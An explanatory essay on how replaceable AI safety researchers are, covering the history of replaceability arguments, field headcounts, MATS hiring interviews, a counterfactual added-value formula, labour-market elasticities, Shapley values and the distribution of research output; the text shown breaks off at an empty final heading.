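# How replaceable are AI safety researchers? Estimating the value of one more hire

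## What does it mean to say that a researcher is replaceable?

*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, starts with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired somebody else, and many of those patients would have survived anyway. So her decision to take the job saves fewer than 100 lives. If, purely for illustration, the other surgeon would have saved 90, her decision saves ten. That figure leaves out the effects of whatever the other surgeon does instead.

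Replaceability is how much of the value a person produces in a job would have come about anyway if they had not taken it. In this example, that is 90 of the 100 lives. The added value of a hire is the total value in the world if the person takes the job, minus the total if they do not. The runner-up is the person the employer would hire if the first choice declined. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful calculation, defines replaceability as how much the impact of a role would change if the next most likely candidate held it. Taken literally, that definition gives a higher replaceability score when the change is bigger, although a bigger change means the person is less replaceable. It also covers only the one job, while added value includes what each candidate would have done elsewhere.

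AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It produces findings, tests and tools, which have no unit of measurement as clear as a life saved. Two researchers in the same post may also do quite different work, especially if they can choose the question, while two surgeons will do much the same operation on the same patient. A junior researcher who runs experiments that someone else designed is closer to the surgeon than a senior researcher who decides which experiments are worth running.

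### How the argument developed

*The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours article, describes a graduate who wants to enter investment banking and give away half his income, but worries about the harm that banks do. If he turns the job down, another applicant takes it and the bank does nearly the same harm, while the donations happen only if he takes it. The article acknowledges that he would still cause some harm by taking the job, and that the applicant he displaces would go on to displace someone else from a different job. It treats these effects as small because banking is so competitive that the choice among the top candidates is close to random. The conclusion depends mostly on that premise, so it no longer follows in a line of work where good candidates are few or uneven.

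The same reasoning that excuses taking a harmful job also discounts the value of taking a good one. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie declined, a slightly less efficient worker would save nine, and she therefore makes a difference of one life a week. If she became a donor instead, nobody else would have given the money in her place. MacAskill chose the nine as an illustration. A page later, he assumed, in what he called a conservative guess, that half of the benefit of a charity job would have happened anyway, which would make Sophie's difference five lives a week. The fivefold gap between these figures suggests how rough estimates of replaceability were.

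*Replaceability*, an essay by Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, takes up what these examples leave out. A reading list on the EA Forum dates it to January 2013. The essay goes through a series of answers, each meant to be less naive than the last. It soon moves beyond the idea that somebody else will do the job, so only the salary matters. One more willing worker slightly lowers the wage, which leads employers to create slightly more jobs of that kind. The size of this effect depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. The essay also considers displacement. The person displaced by the new hire takes job Y, whose would-be holder takes job Z, and so on. If the labour market uses people about efficiently both before and after the newcomer arrives, it hardly matters which job the newcomer picked, because the economy has gained one worker doing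 whatever the market rewards best at the margin.

Christiano then considered that philanthropists and governments pay for things that markets do not, and that workers differ in their skills and in what they care about. He came to think that someone who picks a job for altruistic reasons slightly shifts what the workforce as a whole is willing to work for, but he said he did not know whether the later steps of his argument were sound. Those steps suit a large market with many employers. AI safety is a field of roughly a thousand people, so a chain of displaced applicants may lead out of the field after one or two people.

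Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* disputes the assumption that a hire displaces someone else. Some firms, he wrote, such as the trading firm Jane Street, take every qualified applicant they can find. Because they hire everyone who meets a fixed standard, a new hire doesn't take a job from anyone else. The surgeon's hospital has a fixed number of posts, so each hire there does displace someone. Christiano replied in the comments that the standard itself moves. As more people enter a sector, employers can be choosier, and the higher standard brings back part of the displacement. 80,000 Hours had meanwhile put the underlying question to an economist. Its *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* frames the question as how many extra jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000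 Hours, gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment under Kuhn's essay, without showing how he derived it.

In July 2015 Todd withdrew much of the emphasis that 80,000 Hours had placed on the idea. Some people were misusing it to excuse harmful jobs, by saying the harm would happen without them, and others to dismiss work at a good nonprofit, by saying somebody else would do it. Both conclusions require the true impact to be a tiny fraction of the apparent one, but the argument shows only that it is smaller. If the fraction were a half, as Todd supposed for illustration, a large benefit would still be large, and so would a large harm. He also raised a moral objection to excusing harm, since most moral theories that look beyond consequences hold that it is wrong to hurt someone even if another person was about to do it.

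Todd had three reasons for thinking that the fraction might be well above zero. First, the employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty, in which case the person was not replaceable at all. Second, the first choice may be much better than the runner-up. Organisations often say that hiring is very hard, and Todd took this as a sign that the gap is often wide. Third, the runner-up can go and work for another organisation that does good, and that work can count towards the added value of the person who was hired.

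He also apologised that the charity had been slow to correct the record, and feared that some people had turned away from valuable jobs as a result, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. His accounts of what the charity had claimed differ slightly. In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Todd wrote that it had never told anyone that their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero, but in the 2015 post he admitted that the charity had occasionally suggested that direct impact is typically near zero.

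The retraction was partial. Todd still held that someone who takes a good job and does it worse than the runner-up would have done makes the world worse, however much good they visibly do. He advised applicants to ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. But 80,000 Hours gave no figures for how often posts stay empty, how wide the gap between candidates is or where runners-up end up, and the answer for AI safety researchers depends on those quantities.

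### Who does AI safety research

Four kinds of employer hire these researchers. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Nonprofits include METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, and Redwood Research, which works on ways to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them. Governments run institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities have research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

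Known AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, according to one tally, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. In 2025 the technical researchers worked at 68 active organisations, an average of about nine each, so one hire changes a typical employer a good deal. The tally is rough because it leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that do not call themselves safety organisations, misses some Chinese groups, and lists one nonprofit twice with different headcounts. It also counts 10 technical safety staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, although a member of the center put the number at 18.

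A newer count, from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only the large companies. A secondhand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI, where the 2025 tally lists only 25 people, 15 technical and 10 in governance. Growth over half a year can hardly explain an eightfold difference, so the two counters presumably defined "safety" differently. Mentat notes that the 373 comes with no definition of the term. A total of a thousand or so is best read as an order of magnitude.

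In these organisations, a junior researcher typically writes code, runs experiments and analyses results on a question that someone else chose. A senior researcher can choose research questions, work without guidance and supervise others. The distinction depends more on independence than on years of experience, so someone with a long career in software may still be a junior researcher.

### What employers told MATS

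Much of the public evidence on what employers want comes from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a large training fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor for some weeks or months. It has supported several hundred people since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026). MATS has twice interviewed people across the field about hiring.

In the first round, in the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 conversations of between half an hour and two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It promised them anonymity and published a distilled consensus instead of individual answers. It gathered too little from governance organisations to include them in the analysis. In the second round, in the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman alone conducted and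 analysed these interviews and wrote the report. This round included governance, but with fewer interviews than the technical side.

Neither round of interviews gives a number that could be used to estimate added value. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and described the 2025 report as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", so a reader cannot tell whether three interviewees or twenty held a given view. Interviews with existing employers also miss some of the value of founders, because a small laboratory built around its founder's ideas has little use for a second founder, and nobody can interview the organisations that a missing founder would have started. When a reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that his impression was that they were right in direction.

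MATS is also an interested party, since it trains junior researchers and its 2025 report ends with an appeal for donations. Still, the report's main finding, a shortage of senior people able to supervise, is slightly awkward for a programme that mostly trains newcomers, which makes it somewhat easier to believe. The report's praise for fellowships as a route into jobs deserves more caution.

MATS also used the 2024 interviews to sort researchers into three types, which the later report kept. Iterators are strong experimenters who work quickly through a series of tests, usually within an existing research programme. Connectors link theory to experiment and set new research agendas; MATS counted Christiano as one. Amplifiers have enough technical skill to be useful researchers, but they do the most good by managing people and projects and explaining the work to others. MATS acknowledged that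 few people fit one type neatly and that the types blur as people gain experience.

Iterators, connectors and amplifiers do different kinds of work, and each kind has junior and senior people. An inexperienced iterator can be useful soon after joining a team with a backlog of experiments. An inexperienced connector tends to contribute little for a long time, because the skill comes from years of reading and arguing with others in the field, and MATS found such people hard to identify in advance. Amplifiers often learn their skills outside AI safety, in ordinary management jobs.

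In 2024 the safety teams of AI companies and the smallest nonprofits mostly wanted iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised amplifiers, and few employers of any size were looking for connectors. By late 2025 MATS still found a strong preference for iterators, but most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS also distinguished between research roles at AI companies, which explore new safety ideas, and implementation roles, which build those ideas into products without making them worse in other ways. Implementation roles require senior software engineers, and companies tend to fill them from their own staff.

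An individual researcher can be easy to replace even when employers want many more of the same type. Many interviewees in 2024 said they wanted something like fifty more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. If an employer could take on fifty iterators but was short of good applicants, each one it hired would displace nobody. But an employer might want fifty and have room for only five, with many good applicants for those places, and then each hire would displace someone nearly as good.

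What an employer lacks determines which of these situations it is in. An employer is talent-limited if it would do more good with one more suitable person than with the money that person costs. It is funding-limited if it has suitable people it cannot pay. An employer with both money and applicants can still run out of supervision capacity, which is the number of junior researchers that the available senior researchers can guide without loss of quality.

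People who write about the field's "talent bottleneck" do not always say which shortage they mean. *How much technical talent is there?* starts from the premise that limited access to technical talent holds back AI safety work, and looks for more of it in IT consulting firms. The employers who spoke to MATS said there were plenty of talented juniors but no one to supervise them. These accounts are consistent only if "talent" means people who can work with little guidance. In that case, a large supply of consultants would help to the extent that they can do safety research on their own.

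## How is the added value of one hire calculated?

The added value of one hire is the difference between what happens if she accepts the post and what happens if she declines it. Suppose a nonprofit has offered a research post to its first choice. If she accepts, the runner-up does something else. If she declines, she does her next-best work, and the nonprofit either hires the runner-up or leaves the post empty. Leaving it empty still frees her salary and the hours a supervisor would have spent on her.

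Six quantities go into the comparison. The numbers are invented, and all but the probability are in the same arbitrary unit of research value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | what the hire produces in the job | 10 |
| w | what the runner-up would produce in the job | 7 |
| q | the chance that the post stays empty if the hire declines | 0.3 |
| u | what the money and supervision achieve elsewhere if the post stays empty | 2 |
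| D | what the runner-up does when not hired | 3 |
| A | what the hire would otherwise have done | 4 |

If she accepts, the total is v + D, or 13. If she declines, she produces 4 elsewhere. There is a 70% chance that the runner-up takes the post and produces 7, which is worth 4.9 on average. There is a 30% chance that the post stays empty, in which case the freed money and supervision achieve 2 and the runner-up's other work is worth 3. That is worth 1.5 on average. The second world therefore comes to 10.4, and the hire adds 2.6. In symbols:

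added value = (v + D) − [A + (1−q)w + q(u + D)]

= v − (1−q)w − qu + (1−q)D − A

If we counted only her work, her added value would be 10. Subtracting the runner-up's output gives 3, which is close to her added value of 2.6 only because the omitted terms nearly cancel in this example. If her alternative had been worth 7 instead of 4, her added value would be −0.4 and she would do more good by declining the job.

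The same formula is easier to think about in another order:

added value = (v − A) − (1−q)(w − D) − qu

The first bracket is how much more the hire produces in this job than she would elsewhere. The second is the same difference for the runner-up. So a strong runner-up doesn't necessarily make the hire less valuable. Suppose he would produce 9 in the job and 8 elsewhere, with everything else unchanged. The gap between the two candidates in this job shrinks from 3 to 1, but her added value rises from 2.6 to 4.7, because he would produce only 1 less elsewhere.

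The chance of an empty post, q, can also raise or lower the first choice's added value. 80,000 Hours listed it among the reasons a hire may matter more than the replaceability argument suggests. That is right if w is larger than u + D, meaning that the runner-up would do more good in the post than the runner-up elsewhere and the freed money would do together. In the original example, 7 is larger than 5, so each extra ten percentage points of q adds 0.2. With the stronger runner-up, 9 is smaller than 10, so the employer would do more good by leaving the post empty than by hiring him, and a higher q lowers the first choice's added value.

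The right value for A depends on who is asking. An applicant with offers from two safety teams should count the other offer, which may be worth nearly as much as this one. A funder who wants to know what the field gains by hiring her away from ordinary software work should set A close to zero, which raises the answer from 2.6 to 6.6. Senior researchers tend to have good alternatives within the field, so whether they work in safety at all may matter much more than which safety job they take.

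The value v includes what the hire does for colleagues. A commenter under an EA Forum essay gave the example of a lawyer who each year saves other people four full-time years of paperwork and legal research. For a senior researcher, much of v may be the extra output of the juniors she supervises.

### Adding time

Without a particular hire, the employer would usually have filled the job eventually, so her added value is what she produces before she leaves minus what someone else would have produced in that time. Suppose she stays for 36 months, and that without her the employer would have needed nine months to find someone 80% as productive. That person would have worked for the remaining 27 months and produced as much as she does in 21.6. She therefore adds 14.4 months of her own output, or 40% of what she produces in the job.

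Nine of those 14.4 months come from the time when nobody would have been doing the work, and the other 5.4 from her being better than her replacement. The longer she stays, the smaller the share of her time that counts as added value. She adds 9.6 months (80%) if she leaves after 12 months and 21.6 months (30%) if she stays for 72, and with longer stays the share falls towards 20%, the margin by which she is better. A junior hire adds much less, 3.7 months out of 36, if the employer could have filled the post in two months with someone 95% as good.

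This is the earlier formula with u, D and A set to zero. A post that is empty for a quarter of the period counts the same as one with a one in four chance of being empty throughout. The calculation weights every month equally, so if safety research is worth more now than in three years' time, it understates the value lost to a slow search that leaves the post empty for the first nine months.

### When the runner-up leaves another job

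The runner-up usually has another job, which makes D harder to estimate because he is part of a chain of moves like the one Christiano described. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an EA Forum essay, gives an example in which the runner-up for a software job goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired a less skilled developer. That developer goes to Charity C and replaces someone who was not fully qualified.

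In an example with invented numbers, the runner-up produces 6 at Charity B, where the less skilled developer would have produced 5. That developer instead produces 4 at Charity C, where the unqualified person would have produced 3. The unqualified person leaves for work that doesn't affect the cause. D is the gain of 1 at Charity B plus the gain of 1 at Charity C, or 2, even though the runner-up produces 6. D would be 6 only if the job at Charity B would otherwise have stayed empty, and even then one should subtract the value of what Charity B would have done with the salary. A must be calculated the same way, because the hire would have displaced people in her other job too.

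One commenter objected that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if someone else could have done the job equally well. If the assistant and the runner-up are equally good in the job and the post would certainly have been filled, the formula reduces to D − A. The objection therefore holds if the two would also have done equally well elsewhere. But an assistant with poor alternatives still adds value by freeing a runner-up who has good ones.

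If every post is equally useful and everyone moves up a place when somebody leaves, a researcher's added value is her output minus that of the person who would be hired only if she left. Suppose five researchers would produce 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 in a year, and there are four posts. With all five available, the four best fill the posts and produce 34. Without the best researcher, the other four produce 30, so she adds 4, which is her 10 minus the 6 of the last person hired. Baseball statisticians rate players in much this way, comparing them with the substitute a club would call up rather than with the next-best star.

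Her contribution can be counted in four ways: her whole output (10), her lead over the runner-up (1), her lead over the last person in (4), and the full comparison of two worlds (also 4), which the other three are meant to approximate. Comparing her with the runner-up is wrong because it counts only the first replacement in the chain. It also makes a hire look more valuable in small fields, where the next person down tends to be further behind even with just as many applicants per post.

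Comparing a new hire with the last person to get into the field is a shortcut that probably suits junior researchers better than senior ones. Someone who runs experiments on other people's questions can move between teams fairly easily, so one vacancy can lead to a long series of moves, as each person who moves up leaves a job for someone else. When a senior researcher leaves, the next person may want to study something else, or the employer may redesign the post, so people don't simply move up one job each.

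### The labour-market version

The number of extra jobs a newcomer creates depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows when pay rises by 1%.

Suppose a field has 1,000 workers and one more arrives, so that supply grows by 0.1%. Pay slips a little. Employers respond by creating jobs, while some workers drift off to other fields, and pay stops falling when the two responses together have absorbed the newcomer. If d is 0.5 and s is 1.5, that happens when pay has fallen by 0.05%. Employers have added a quarter of a job, and three quarters of a person has left. The general formula is:

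extra jobs per newcomer = d / (s + d)

If the number of posts is fixed, d is zero and the answer is zero. If the standard is fixed, d is extremely large and the answer approaches one. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, the economist 80,000 Hours consulted in 2014, reached the same results with supply and demand diagrams, including the result of half a job when the two elasticities are equal.

The quarter of a job that each newcomer creates is an average. Most newcomers don't change the number of jobs, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a post. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argued that if 1,000 extra workers would have an effect, then each has on average a thousandth of that effect, even though one extra worker would usually have none.

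It is hard to estimate s and d for a particular occupation. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cited one study with estimates of 1.3 to 3.8 for the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital, and a later study with an estimate of 0.1. If d were 0.5, each newcomer would add about 0.12 jobs at an elasticity of 3.8 and 0.83 jobs at an elasticity of 0.1. Since estimates vary this much even for nurses, a very large occupation, we shouldn't expect a reliable figure for AI safety researchers.

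His guesses about types of work are more useful. He expected each newcomer to add less than half a job in banking and consulting, where people can easily move to similar work, and more than half in charities, where people care about the work and accept lower pay. Medical schools have a capped number of places, so an extra applicant adds no doctors, but a qualified doctor enters a more ordinary market and adds about half a job. He thought that employers rarely hired everyone who met a fixed standard when filling junior posts, but that this became more plausible as people acquired specialised skills. AI safety looks broadly similar. A fellowship with a set number of places resembles a medical school, and an employer that has spent a year searching for a senior researcher is closer to hiring anyone who meets its standard.

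This estimate is uncertain because the model assumes that workers are equally skilled and that pay moves freely. A nonprofit that relies on grants may not be able to create a post, however low researchers' pay falls. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also noted that employers in knowledge-based work can't easily replace workers with anything else, which keeps d low and lowers the estimate.

In the first formula, d/(s + d) can replace q. Both are the chance that the hire pushes nobody out, but q covers the case where her post would have been empty, while d/(s + d) covers the case where her arrival leads to an extra job. Using 0.25 in place of 0.3 in the first example lowers the added value from 2.6 to 2.5.

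### Two measurements of displacement

Economists have sometimes observed displacement directly, which helps because the elasticities are so uncertain. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on job counselling for young, educated job seekers in France. They divided the participating areas into 235 local labour markets and randomly chose whether to offer intensive help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible people in each. They then randomly chose which individuals in each area would get the offer. This let them compare people without an offer in areas that had the programme with people in areas that did not.

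*Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, from the research network J-PAL, reports that after eight months, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term employment than neighbours who were not. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have found it than similar people in areas without the programme. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from other job seekers' losses, and the remaining 0.4 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the most competitive job markets, the neighbours' disadvantage was 7.7 points. By twelve months, the people offered the programme no longer had an advantage.

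The programme helped people look for work, and only 35% of those offered this help accepted it. It did little to change the number of jobs. A fellowship that mainly made its graduates more visible to employers would probably have similar results, while one that made them better researchers would also raise v. The French job seekers were recent graduates who had not found stable work for at least six months, so the comparison with senior researchers is weak.

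Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied much more senior people. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated when their country broke up, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's summary of the paper (2012). They brought ideas that Americans had not seen, but the Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published less than expected from their earlier careers. Many moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing early. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the lost output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

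So even excellent researchers can mostly displace others if the number of posts hardly changes. The newcomers competed for space in journals as well as for jobs, and counts of papers and citations may miss some of the value of their ideas. AI safety has been growing far faster than academic mathematics was, but that doesn't prove that each newcomer creates a post. If donors and companies decide how many posts there are, headcount can nearly triple, as it did between 2022 and 2025, while d stays close to zero.

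### Whether the runner-up wants the same things

In the first example, each extra unit of D raises the value of hiring the first choice by 0.7, because there is a 70% chance that hiring her frees the runner-up for something else. She adds 0.5 when D is zero and 4.7 when D is 6. A runner-up who shares her aims will look for other work that serves them, which is why *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* limits its argument to charity staff and to civil servants doing uncontroversially good work. It excludes party politics, where the next-best candidate may want the opposite, and people who take a well-paid job to donate, since the runner-up would probably keep the money.

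If the runner-up only wanted an interesting engineering job, D is about zero from the point of view of AI safety. It may even be negative if, as some people think, making AI more capable does net harm. On that view, a runner-up who does that work instead might have a D of −2, which would lower the hire's added value to −0.9.

Differing aims can also change w, and this matters more in senior posts. A junior researcher who is indifferent to safety can still run the experiments he is assigned, so w stays at 7 and the first choice adds only 0.5, less than in the original example. An equally indifferent senior researcher picks his own questions, and may pick ones that do little for safety. If that lowers w to 3, the first choice adds 3.3, more than in the original example.

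Shared aims don't guarantee a large D either, because the runner-up has to find useful work. If supervisors are as scarce as employers told MATS, a rejected junior who cares about AI safety may still end up in ordinary software work. A senior runner-up is more likely to find useful work because he can do it without a supervisor. Also, the further along a chain of moves people are, the less reason there is to expect them to care about AI safety in particular.

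### Must the individual values sum to the total?

The values that individuals add often don't sum to the value they produce together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, considered this a defect of comparing the world with a person's contribution to the world without it. In one example, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good. The project would produce nothing if either gift were missing, so each person adds 15 units, for an apparent total of 30. The sum can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and if either would have done it without the other, each adds zero. The same can happen with harm. Sempere imagined ten people each releasing a copy of the language model GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. None of the ten makes a difference individually, because the other nine would have released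 it anyway.

His alternative comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. A person's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. The values always sum to the total. Alice and Bob get 7.5 each, and Newton and Leibniz each get half the value of calculus.

If we ignore empty posts and work elsewhere, the hiring example has three participants. The nonprofit and its first choice together produce 10, and the nonprofit and the runner-up together produce 7.

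| Order of joining | Nonprofit | First choice | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, first choice, runner-up | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nonprofit, runner-up, first choice | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| First choice, nonprofit, runner-up | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First choice, runner-up, nonprofit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Runner-up, nonprofit, first choice | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Runner-up, first choice, nonprofit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6.17** | **2.67** | **1.17** |

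The averages sum to 10, apart from rounding. Comparing the worlds with and without each party gives 10 for the nonprofit, 3 for the first choice and nothing for the runner-up, a total of 13. The runner-up gets some credit in the averages, even though he never did the job, because he could have done it.

When the applicants are equally good and otherwise idle, the employer's share of the credit is n/(n+1) for n applicants. The employer gets 50% with one applicant and 75% with three. With seven, the employer gets 87.5%, not the 85.71% Sempere gave, which is the figure for six. So in a crowded junior market, most of the credit goes to whoever created the post.

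People dispute whether Shapley values are the right way to think about cooperation, though *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them indisputably correct. The best objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a case that Philosophy Now reprints, a hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue, and nobody else can take your place. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Your Shapley value for the rescue is 25 lives, the same as an equal share, because all four of you are indispensable. If you maximised your own credit, you would therefore go elsewhere, and fifty more people would die than if you had joined the rescue.

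A defender of Shapley values can reply that if the other three have already committed, their choices are fixed and only yours is open. That seems right, but as Sempere himself noted, with only one agent the Shapley value gives the same result as comparing the two worlds.

He had a better case for his method when nobody has committed yet. Suppose twenty people can either all join a project worth 100 that needs every one of them, or each do something worth 10 alone, for a total of 200. If each expects the other nineteen to join, leaving would lose 100 and gain 10, so they all stay and achieve half of what they could have. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending the comparison of two worlds, discusses a similar case with four rescuers and argues that it is better to leave if the others would then leave too, and better to join if they will join regardless.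 Both points are correct, but they don't get the group out of the worse arrangement when everyone is waiting for everyone else. To get out, the members have to compare the worlds that follow from each plan and choose a plan together. A few safety organisations with similar aims could do this when they want to hire the same researcher.

A commenter under the essay suggested that the two sides were answering different questions, one about dividing credit and the other about deciding what to do. *Shapley values an introductory example* uses the method to divide credit, splitting a three-player team's winnings in a card game. Credit also needs dividing in AI safety when a fellowship, a funder and an employer each report the full value of the same researcher, because a donor who added up their reports would count her three times.

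Even when used to divide credit, the Shapley value depends on who counts as a participant. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state provides vaccination and a small charity sends reminders, which lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, although the charity does the same work in both cases. A researcher's share would shrink in the same way if one counted her supervisor, funder and employer separately, but the difference between the world with her and the world without her would stay the same.

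## How much better is the first choice than the runner-up?

In the worked example, the first choice produced 10 and the runner-up 7. Nobody seems to have measured the real gap in AI safety, which is hard because the runner-up rarely gets to do the same job. The gap should depend on how many people apply and how widely they differ. The gap an employer perceives also depends on how well it can judge applicants.

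Even with hundreds of applicants, the first choice can be much better than the runner-up, depending on how ability varies. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses a spreadsheet to draw imaginary applicants at random and compare the best two. In a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height, most people are close to the average and extreme outliers are very rare. In a log-normal distribution, which is closer to how incomes vary, most people are at modest levels and a few are far ahead. As more people applied, the gap between the best two shrank with the normal distribution and grew with the log-normal one.

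A bigger pool contains more people who might be nearly as good as the best applicant, which narrows the gap between the first choice and the runner-up. It is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, which widens the gap. The second effect is larger if applicants vary enough in ability. 80,000 Hours modeled this variation with a log-normal distribution, in which the parameter sigma sets the spread, and found that at a sigma of 0.4 the gap stays about the same however many people apply.

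The expected gap between the best and second best of n applicants is

expected gap = n ∫ F(x)^(n−1) [1 − F(x)] dx

where F(x) is the share of people whose ability is below x. The quantity under the integral, multiplied by n, is the chance that exactly one applicant is above x. That is also the chance that x lies between the best applicant and the runner-up, so adding it up over every level of ability gives the average distance between them.

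For a normal distribution, the gap is 0.54 standard deviations with 10 applicants, 0.36 with 100 and 0.29 with 1,000. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The gap keeps falling slowly, to about 0.20 with a million applicants, although the 80,000 Hours chart seems to level out at around 0.3.

A Pareto distribution has a longer tail than a log-normal one. With a shape parameter a of 3, doubling an ability level cuts the number of people above it to an eighth. The best applicant's expected output is a/(a−1) times the second best's, whatever the size of the pool, which is 1.5 times when a is 3. Half the time the best applicant is less than 26% ahead, but a few very large leads raise the average.

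An exponential distribution lies between these and the normal. Under it, the expected gap between the first choice and the runner-up is the same in a pool of ten as in a pool of a thousand.

The table gives the runner-up's expected output as a share of the first choice's. If the post would certainly be filled, that share is the first choice's replaceability in the job.

| Distribution of ability | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
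|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation a quarter of the average | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Exponential | 66% | 81% | 87% |
| Log-normal, sigma of 1 | 54% | 66% | 72% |
| Pareto, a of 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The most surprising claim in the 80,000 Hours analysis is that, when ability varies enough, more applicants make the top candidate less replaceable. Her absolute lead over the runner-up does grow, roughly tripling in the log-normal case as the pool goes from 10 to 1,000 applicants. But the runner-up improves proportionally more than she does, so a larger share of her work would have happened anyway. The 80,000 Hours conclusion still holds because added value depends on the absolute lead, but "less replaceable" is a confusing way to put it.

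The number of posts also matters. One organisation that was hiring ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had many similar candidates and found it hard to choose. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. In the Pareto case, the tenth applicant should produce about 3% more than the eleventh. But if the best applicant drops out, the eleventh gets a place, and the best should produce almost three times as much as the eleventh. A big junior hiring round can therefore include people who are almost perfectly replaceable and one or two who are not, although the employer may not know which are which.

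### Which distribution fits research?

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 fields published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. A Pareto distribution fitted the counts better than a normal one in all 54 fields. In agriculture, a normal distribution would put about 35 people at ten or more articles, but 460 people had that many.

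This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count includes only people with at least one such article. In computer science, probably the closest of the fields to AI safety, the average was 1.45 articles, so at least 55% of the authors had exactly one. A bell curve can't fit data with so many people at the minimum, so another distribution can easily fit better. The count also gives every co-author full credit for an article, and it treats someone who left research after a year the same as someone who stayed for the whole period.

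Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) also objected to the measures. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, they set out seven conditions a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about how job performance varies. For example, it should cover the full range of performers and compare people in similar jobs over a fixed period. When they used measures that came closer to meeting the conditions, a normal distribution fitted the data better. They concluded that much of the extreme skew in such data comes from how people measure performance.

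Aguinis later moved away from the Pareto result. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions on 229 datasets of individual output, including that of researchers in the same fields. A pure Pareto-type curve fit best in only 5 datasets, a log-normal curve in 13 and a normal curve in 11. In 171 datasets, or 75%, the best fit was either an exponential curve or one that starts like a Pareto and then falls away exponentially. Computer science was in this last group, but only after applying a tie-breaking rule that favours the less flexible curve when the data don't clearly favour one curve.

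So the exponential row of the table is probably the best guide of the four. In that row, the runner-up in a pool of 100 produces about 80% as much as the first choice. This is still a guess, because articles are a poor measure of the value of safety research and none of these studies looked at people applying for the same job. 80,000 Hours pointed out that people who would be very bad at a job, or are overqualified for it, rarely apply. The absence of weak candidates hardly affects the gap between the best two, but the absence of overqualified ones may shrink it a good deal.

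Output may also be distributed differently in junior and senior posts. Joo and colleagues argue that output becomes more uniform where an employer sets a floor and a ceiling on what people can do. They cite a finding by Beck's team that publication counts follow a normal distribution among untenured psychologists in research departments, which tend to dismiss people who publish little. A junior safety researcher who runs a set list of experiments also has something like a ceiling, since even a brilliant one can't do much more than finish the list quickly and carefully. A senior researcher might choose a question that turns out to be worthless or one that occupies fifty other people for years, so the value of senior work may have a longer tail. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in AI safety.

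### What if the employer ranks people wrongly?

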